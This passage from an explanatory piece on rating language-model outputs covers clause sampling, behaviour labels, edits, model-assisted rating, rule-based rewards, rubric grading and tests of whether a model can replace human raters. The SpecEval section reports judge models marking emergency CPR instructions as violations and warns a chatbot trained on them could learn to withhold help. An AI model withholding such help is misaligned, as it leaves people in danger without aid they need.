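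Sampling works less well when errors are rare. If a summary of 20 clauses contains one dangerous error, a rater who sees a random half has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues note this limit, but the systems they tested made many errors.

Halving the number of clauses doesn't halve the work either. In a separate test on the stories, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds for each of the first five, because they were still learning the source. If the first five clauses take 116 seconds each and later ones take 30, each clause cut beyond the fifth saves only 30 seconds.

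| How the raters divide 20 clauses | Time per rater | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One rater judges all 20 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| One rater judges a sample of 10 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Two raters judge 10 each | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Four raters judge 5 each | 10 minutes | 39 minutes |

Sampling half the clauses saves less than a third of the time. Dividing all 20 among four raters more than doubles the total.

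Krishna and colleagues tried to reduce how much raters had to read by automatically highlighting relevant passages in the source. Raters judged the first five clauses faster with the highlights (85 seconds per clause instead of 116) but were slightly slower overall (48 seconds per clause instead of 41). Accuracy was 92% with the highlights and 93% without them. Three of the five raters who answered a questionnaire said the highlights were not enough to judge from without reading the whole source, and the other two said they were sometimes enough for the stories.

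### Labels for behaviour

A rater can also look for specific behaviour instead of grading a general quality. To judge consistency, for example, the rater might mark every reply in which a chatbot contradicts itself. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested this approach, which they call ABC-Eval, in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. They used 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between students and four chatbots.

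Their form had 16 yes-or-no labels, including "ignores what the user just said" and "contradicts something it said earlier". The researchers divided these labels into eight tasks, so a rater judged one to four labels at a time. Before starting a task, raters practised on three conversations and saw an explanation of their mistakes after each. Only those who did well enough on the third could continue.

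Raters also judged the same conversations using three better-known methods. They scored each chatbot message from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, scored the whole conversation on the same qualities, and compared two conversations.

| Method | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|
| Behaviour labels, after dropping the less useful ones | 15.2 |
| Scales for each message | 19.9 |
| Scales for the whole conversation | 2.8 |
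| Comparison of two conversations | 4.4 |

Raters agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most of the scales and comparisons, though the training may have contributed. Some labels also distinguished the chatbots better. The self-contradiction label showed significant differences between five of the six pairs of chatbots. Each of the two consistency scales showed differences between two pairs, and the consistency comparison showed a difference between only one pair. The exception was relevance, where rating each message on a scale worked at least as well as the labels.

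Behaviour labels took less time than scoring every message, but more than five times as long as scoring the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues acknowledge that whole-conversation scores may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding the behaviour labels, or a relevant subset, when researchers want to know a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) later used only the nine labels that had been most informative about quality.

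### Corrections in place of scores

Two raters may agree that a summary needs work but disagree about whether it deserves a 1 or a 2. Chaganty and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers edit summaries to improve them, and measured how much the summaries changed. Editing is more work for raters, but they don't have to decide what each point on a scale means.

The edits were more consistent than the scores. The researchers divided the variation between raters by the variation between summaries, so a lower number means less noise. This ratio was 1.00 for overall quality scores and 0.36 for edits. But collecting edits raised the cost of a summary from about $0.15 to $0.40.

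Whether this is worth the money depends on what the developer wants to measure. If each rating covers a new summary, the relative uncertainty of a system's average is

relative variance = (1 + noise) / number of ratings

With 100 scores, this comes to (1 + 1.00)/100 = 0.02. Edits reach the same precision with 68 ratings, because (1 + 0.36)/68 = 0.02. The scores would cost $15 and the edits about $27. Edits compare better when a developer wants a precise rating of one particular summary, because only the noise between raters then matters. In that case, 36 edits are as precise as 100 scores and cost slightly less, at $14.40.

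Edits also measure something different from scores. In the Denver example, a rater can correct answer A by replacing "100" with "95", but has to delete a whole sentence to make answer B fit the requested length. A measure based on the amount of changed text would rank the false answer higher. Chaganty and colleagues avoided this problem by using edits only to judge language quality. They caution that changing the task changes what counts as the right answer.

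Raters had to improve any summary they scored poorly on any quality, which also made the scores more consistent and reduced careless work. But the rule gave raters a reason to avoid low scores, just as people learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings follow-up questions. The researchers rejected work from people who finished too quickly or consistently made tiny edits, but these checks would not catch someone who gave high scores to avoid editing.

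### Sending items to the right rater

A rater with relevant expertise spends less time looking things up and may need only part of the guide. Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers who had analysed biomedical articles to check the biomedical summaries, and people with backgrounds in English, creative writing or education to check the stories. Finch and colleagues trained and tested raters separately for each task, so a rater could qualify to judge factual errors without learning the rules for empathy.

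Neither project compared matched raters with unmatched ones, so neither shows how much matching improved the labels. Matching can also be expensive, and some languages may have no trained MQM experts to hire. Kocmi and colleagues simplified the task so that a larger pool of raters could do it. A developer who doesn't need error categories can send most translations to bilingual speakers and reserve experts for the cases that need them.

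Matching also requires a person or software to identify an item's subject before a rater opens it. Mistakes are inevitable, so raters need a way to pass an item on. In 2024, Google removed that option in most cases by telling Gemini's raters not to skip specialist prompts. DeepMind let raters skip, without losing pay or standing, any rule or conversation that might upset them, but a rater could already have read the upsetting part of a conversation before deciding to skip it.

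### Questions that appear only when needed

A conditional form hides questions that don't apply to the item. When Chaganty and colleagues had crowdworkers judge answers to search questions, some answers made no sense, such as "monogenic bone diseases" for "what genes cause osteoporosis". Raters were confused when they had to call such answers correct or incorrect. The researchers solved this by first asking whether the question was understandable and the answer plausible. Only raters who said yes were then asked whether each source paragraph supported the answer.

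Skipping later questions based on the first saves the most time when the first question is quick and often rules out the rest. But a mistake on the first question also skips the later ones, so a rater who wrongly calls an answer implausible never checks it against the sources. A rater in a hurry could also call an answer implausible on purpose to avoid the remaining questions.

Sparrow's form avoided this incentive. Raters answered two questions about each reply. The first was whether the reply was plausible. The second was whether the reply's quotation from the web supported it or, if it had no quotation, whether facts from the internet could support it. Because the reply determined which version appeared, and both had two questions, raters could not shorten the form by changing an answer. Apple could similarly hide its rule about relying only on the user's text when the user hasn't supplied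 any.

### More judgements in total

The main objection to dividing the work is that it can cost more than it saves. By the earlier estimate, one rater needs 7.5 minutes for Apple's form, with 4.2 minutes for reading and 3.3 for everything else. If six raters each take one category, they all have to read the answers, and the total rises to

6 × 4.2 + 3.3 = 28.5 minutes

Dividing the work shortens the average rater's task by only about 37%, to 4.75 minutes, while the project pays for nearly four times as much work. Each rater might learn the relevant sixth of the guide in about 35 minutes instead of spending 3.5 hours on all of it, but this saving matters less the longer they stay on the project. Dividing the work therefore makes most sense when the answers are short and the guide is long and changes often.

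The total rises this much only if the developer wants every judgement on every item. For the experiment on general and specific rules, DeepMind limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue and had two raters judge each rule. Covering all 23 rules this way would take at least ten raters per conversation. Glaese and colleagues say this was not their usual procedure.

The researchers normally relied on the rule reward model to score replies on rules that raters had not judged. Their counts for each rule add up to 27,522 ratings, some of them from ordinary conversations. Judging all 14,576 conversations from the rule-breaking task once against each of the 23 rules would have taken about 335,000 ratings. The reward model learned from the smaller set and could then score any new reply on every rule. This saves raters a great deal of work, but nobody checks most of the scores,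 and those for rules with few ratings are likely to be less reliable.

### Conflicts that no rater sees

Dividing the work can also hide a conflict between rules. One rater finds that answer B about Denver breaks the one-sentence limit, and another finds that it is true. Neither has to decide whether a true answer in two sentences is better than a false one in one sentence, so the developer must decide when combining the ratings.

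DeepMind used formulas to combine the separate scores for Sparrow's replies. The training reward was a sum, so a reply could break a rule and make up for it with higher scores elsewhere. When Sparrow chose between several draft replies, it used a stricter calculation that multiplied a draft's probabilities of following each of the 23 rules and took the 23rd root of the product. Suppose a draft is certain to follow 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last. A plain average gives it 0.96, while the stricter method gives it 0.82. A popular reply can therefore still win under the stricter method despite almost certainly breaking a rule.

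The raters who chose between replies could not settle these conflicts either. Many had never worked on the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". The preference model would then reward what the rule model was meant to discourage. A rater using a form like Apple's sees both the broken rule and the better answer, and can apply the priority rule if they remember it.

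ESA partly solves this by having the same person mark the errors and give the overall score. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced that score with one calculated from the marked errors, the ranking of translators matched the standard less well. An overall judgement therefore seems worth keeping, even on a form with few other questions. DeepMind could have adapted this idea by showing its preference raters which rules each reply appeared to break. The raters would have had slightly more to read, but at least one person would have seen the conflict before choosing.

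## Having models assist or replace the rater

A model could also list the rules that each reply appears to break. The rater would check the list and still make the final judgement. Some developers go further and let a model apply the criteria, while people write them and check a sample of the results.

### Faults for the rater to check

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, tested a simple form of assistance. Five raters scored 100 replies from machine-written conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the faults GPT-4 had found in each reply, such as a contradiction or a repetition, and could revise their scores. They did not see GPT-4's own score.

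The average correlation between one rater's scores and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation with GPT-4's hidden scores rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Raters changed their scores only where GPT-4 had listed a fault, mostly lowering them. They may have noticed real problems they had missed, since raters who checked a sample of GPT-4's fault-finding considered 86% of it correct. But showing five people the same list tends to bring their scores together even if the list is wrong. No comparison group reviewed its scores without the list, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

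Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) also measured time in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Professional translators used Error Span Annotation, in which they mark errors and then score the whole passage. GPT-4 had already highlighted likely errors, and the translators could delete, move or add marks. Only the translators gave the score.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
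|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between different raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted error marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged passage scored lower than the original | 86% | 76% |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because GPT-4 had placed so many of the marks. The time per passage, which determines what a developer pays, fell by only about 10%.

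Skipping some passages altogether could save raters more work. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the passages, and raters left 88% of those unmarked too. If the researchers had given these passages a perfect score without showing them to raters, only one pair of translation systems would have changed order.

The researchers left the planted errors unhighlighted to test whether raters relied too heavily on the highlights. Raters with suggestions marked more of these errors but were less likely to lower the passage's score. They did respond to the model's mistakes, accepting 84% of its suggestions in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it.

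Reviewing computer code takes much longer than checking a short translation. In a project described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, which gave the people rating the critiques specific bugs to look for.

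CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, which is a different benefit from saving time. They also removed some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints, though more of these remained than in critiques written without help.

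The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But a developer could use a critic this way to choose which answers to recheck.

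### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how much of a model's reasoning a rater should see. They built a fact-checking model that divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They treated the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

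They tested the model and a group of online workers on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of the raters | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with raters judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown search results and quotations | 91.3% |

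On the 280 uncertain sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. This difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the improvement from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the result may be slightly optimistic. For the total to reach 91.3%, raters who saw the evidence must have been right on about 85% of the 280.

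Raters who saw the model's explanation, confidence and verdict relied on the model too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Raters who see only a quotation still have to decide whether it supports the sentence they are checking.

Dividing the sentences this way also saves much more work than highlighting errors does. The workers completed about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings. At that rate, people would need about 420 hours for all 1,918 sentences but only 61 hours for the 280 uncertain ones.

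As raters got better at the task with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once, with new raters, could therefore keep using it after it has become useless or harmful.

### How suggestions change the labels

Suggestions can have a much larger effect when there is no clear fact to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They could give each quote one or more of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text or as highlighted options on the form.

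| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters who got suggestions also had to say how helpful they found them, which could explain some of the extra time. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down, but it gives no evidence that they save time. Raters with suggestions were more confident in their answers but did no better on test questions with a widely agreed answer.

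The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Without them, a majority of raters agreed on four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when the suggestions were shown as text.

Labels from raters who saw a model's suggestions can't provide an independent test of that model. Suppose a model gives the same label as unassisted raters on 60 of 100 items. If raters who see its suggestions adopt them on half of the other 40, the model will match the raters on 80 items. Its apparent accuracy rises by 20 percentage points although the model has not changed.

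Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing labels and unwanted ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters had seen Llama's suggestions. Raters also agree with each other more when they see suggestions, so a developer who uses agreement as a quality check would not notice a problem.

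The problem can also affect comparisons between models. In the translation experiment, the ratings made with GPT-4's highlights put a GPT-4-based system first. Zouhar and colleagues consider this a sign of bias and suggest that the model supplying the highlights should not be the one behind a system being rated. For test data, it is safer for raters to finish their labels before they see any suggestions.

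The crowdworkers' task was deliberately ambiguous, and specialists might have resisted the suggestions more. But many categories on a rating form are also ambiguous. For example, choosing the warmer of two replies to someone whose cat has died is more like labelling the New York quotes than checking the boiling point of water in Denver.

### Cutting a guide into propositions

A developer can also have a model apply the guide without a rater. OpenAI did this for its safety rules, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, partly because human raters had filled gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In conversations about self-harm, for example, some favoured answers that gave an American hotline number, which is of little use to people in other countries.

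The method has six steps:

1. The researchers decide what kind of reply each type of request should receive. A request for help with fraud, for instance, might call for a short refusal.
2. They write propositions that are either true or false of a reply, such as "apologises briefly", "says that it cannot help", "judges the user" and "gives the forbidden information".
3. They specify which combinations of these are ideal, less good or unacceptable. An ideal refusal apologises and declines without judging the user.
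4. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability, p, that each proposition is true.
5. The researchers combine these probabilities in a weighted sum, fitting each weight, w, on examples so that ideal replies score higher than worse ones.
6. They add this total to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, then use the result to train the chatbot:

reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

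Like a specific checklist question, each proposition requires only a narrow judgement. If OpenAI changes its policy on apologies, the researchers can edit the rules and refit the weights without paying raters to relabel old comparisons.

Mu and colleagues scored the trained models on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and one trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7. This is good evidence that rule-based rewards work for refusals, where researchers can describe an ideal reply in a few propositions. It is weaker evidence for qualities such as the originality of an essay, which are much harder to break down into propositions.

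### Criteria for a single conversation

The propositions for a refusal apply to many requests, but most questions need their own criteria. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for harmful or unwanted content. The model GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each one.

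score = points earned / highest possible points

The Denver item could have three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a temperature of about 95 °C | 7 | Not met | Met |
| Is one sentence long | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the sea-level figure for Denver | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | −3 | 7 |

The highest possible total is 10, so answer A scores −0.3 and answer B scores 0.7. The points serve as a priority rule here, because the false temperature loses more points than the second sentence. But the physician or other expert has to balance the points correctly for each conversation.

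OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' judgements of whether answers met criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, the average of its F1 scores for criteria that were met and criteria that were not. It scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas.

GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but 0.71 still leaves many disagreements. The check also covered only the shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that individual physicians wrote for particular conversations.

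Developers can use such scores for training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on criteria written for individual prompts. They tried both adding up a grader's verdicts on each criterion and asking the grader for one score based on the whole list. Language models drafted the criteria, so this approach can also move part of the writing to models. Any mistake in a criterion affects every answer the model produces for that prompt during training.

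### Checking a published specification

Several AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and a model can judge whether answers follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against such documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and against the 23 rules that DeepMind wrote for Sparrow. A model wrote 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements. A judge model then read one statement at a time, with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether the reply complied.

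The main measure used a developer's own model to judge its answers. Anthropic's model complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't describe the developers' current products. The documents also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to tell whether Google's model behaved worse or faced stricter rules.

A judge can follow a rule and still reach a poor verdict. One statement in OpenAI's document is that the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also avoid prescribing a solution and offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. When a test prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked these replies as violations because the instructions were too specific.

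Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the narrow wording of the statement and missed its purpose. They also warn that this problem matters more as developers use natural-language statements as training rewards. A chatbot trained on the judges' verdicts could learn to withhold CPR instructions in an emergency. A human rater might have made the same mistake, but would have been more likely to notice that the rule made no sense and ask about it.

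### Where the work goes

When a model applies the criteria, people spend less time rating answers and more time writing, testing and correcting the criteria. Whether this saves time depends on how often a developer reuses the criteria. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write criteria for one prompt and five minutes to judge an answer by hand. The criteria start to save time with the seventh answer. During training, a developer may score many answers to each prompt, so the saving can be large. To compare just two answers, writing the criteria would take three times as long as judging the answers directly.

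This calculation assumes that the expert can write the criteria before seeing the answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found otherwise in *Who Validates the Validators?* Nine people who build AI products used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to grade some answers, and looked for automatic checks that matched their grades. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading led them to add new criteria when they saw unexpected faults and to reinterpret old ones. The researchers call this criteria drift.

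Suppose an expert grading answers about the boiling point of water in Denver starts with the criterion "gives the correct boiling point". The tenth answer gives 95 °C but describes it as the boiling point at sea level. The expert may then add a criterion about explanations, which the first nine grades don't reflect. A developer who compares a model's grades with all ten of the expert's might mistake the effect of this change for an error by the model.

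The expert therefore has to look at some answers, settle the criteria and then regrade the earlier answers. Nine people are too few to estimate how often such changes occur, but OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT's question about "potentially harmful" answers. Revising the criteria for one prompt is easier than revising a 170-page guide because the change affects nothing else, but with 5,000 prompts, experts have 5,000 lists to maintain.

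### When a model may stand in for a rater

A developer still needs to know whether the model judges well enough to replace people. Human raters disagree with the majority too, so a fixed accuracy target isn't enough to decide this. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the model with each rater in turn. The test requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

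Suppose three raters have labelled 100 answers as harmful or harmless. The test sets the first rater aside and checks, for each answer, whether the model or that rater agrees with more of the other two. Suppose they do equally well on 70 answers, the rater does better on 18 and the model does better on 12. With ties counted for both, the model does at least as well on 82% of the answers and the rater on 88%. The model beats this rater if

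model's share > rater's share − allowance

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance reflects the extra cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. In this example, the model clears the bar of 78% for a crowdworker, but not by enough to rule out chance. It clears the bar of 68% for an expert easily. The test then repeats the comparison for the other two raters, corrects for having made several comparisons, and approves the model if it beats at least half of them.

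A model can therefore pass even if it does worse than the raters somewhat more often than it does better. That may be a sensible tradeoff when experts are expensive, but passing the test doesn't mean the model is as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbot conversations. That task is the closest to preference rating, but the dataset had only 120 items, and the models are now old. Results also varied within a dataset. In one, raters judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Every model did well on sensitivity, but every model failed on the same four of the other nine qualities. A developer with a form like Apple's should therefore test models on each category separately.

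The test requires the same raters to label a shared set of items, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the model included must stay above 0.56 by a statistically significant margin.

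This version updates the evidence by testing 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five ways of prompting each model, they passed in 95. The second figure may be slightly too high, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed when labelling restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging persuasiveness. A model may still disagree with human raters who agree closely with each other. On a dataset about loneliness, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model reduced it to 0.61 at best.

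Omar and colleagues used photographs with known labels to check whether passing reflects accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is of little use to a developer when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech recordings were below that threshold. A model can also pass by matching the majority's ratings but not those of a smaller group with different views, unless the developer tests each group separately.

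Both tests depend on raters who worked without the model. If the raters saw its suggestions or secretly asked a chatbot for answers, their labels would resemble the model's, and the model could pass for that reason alone.
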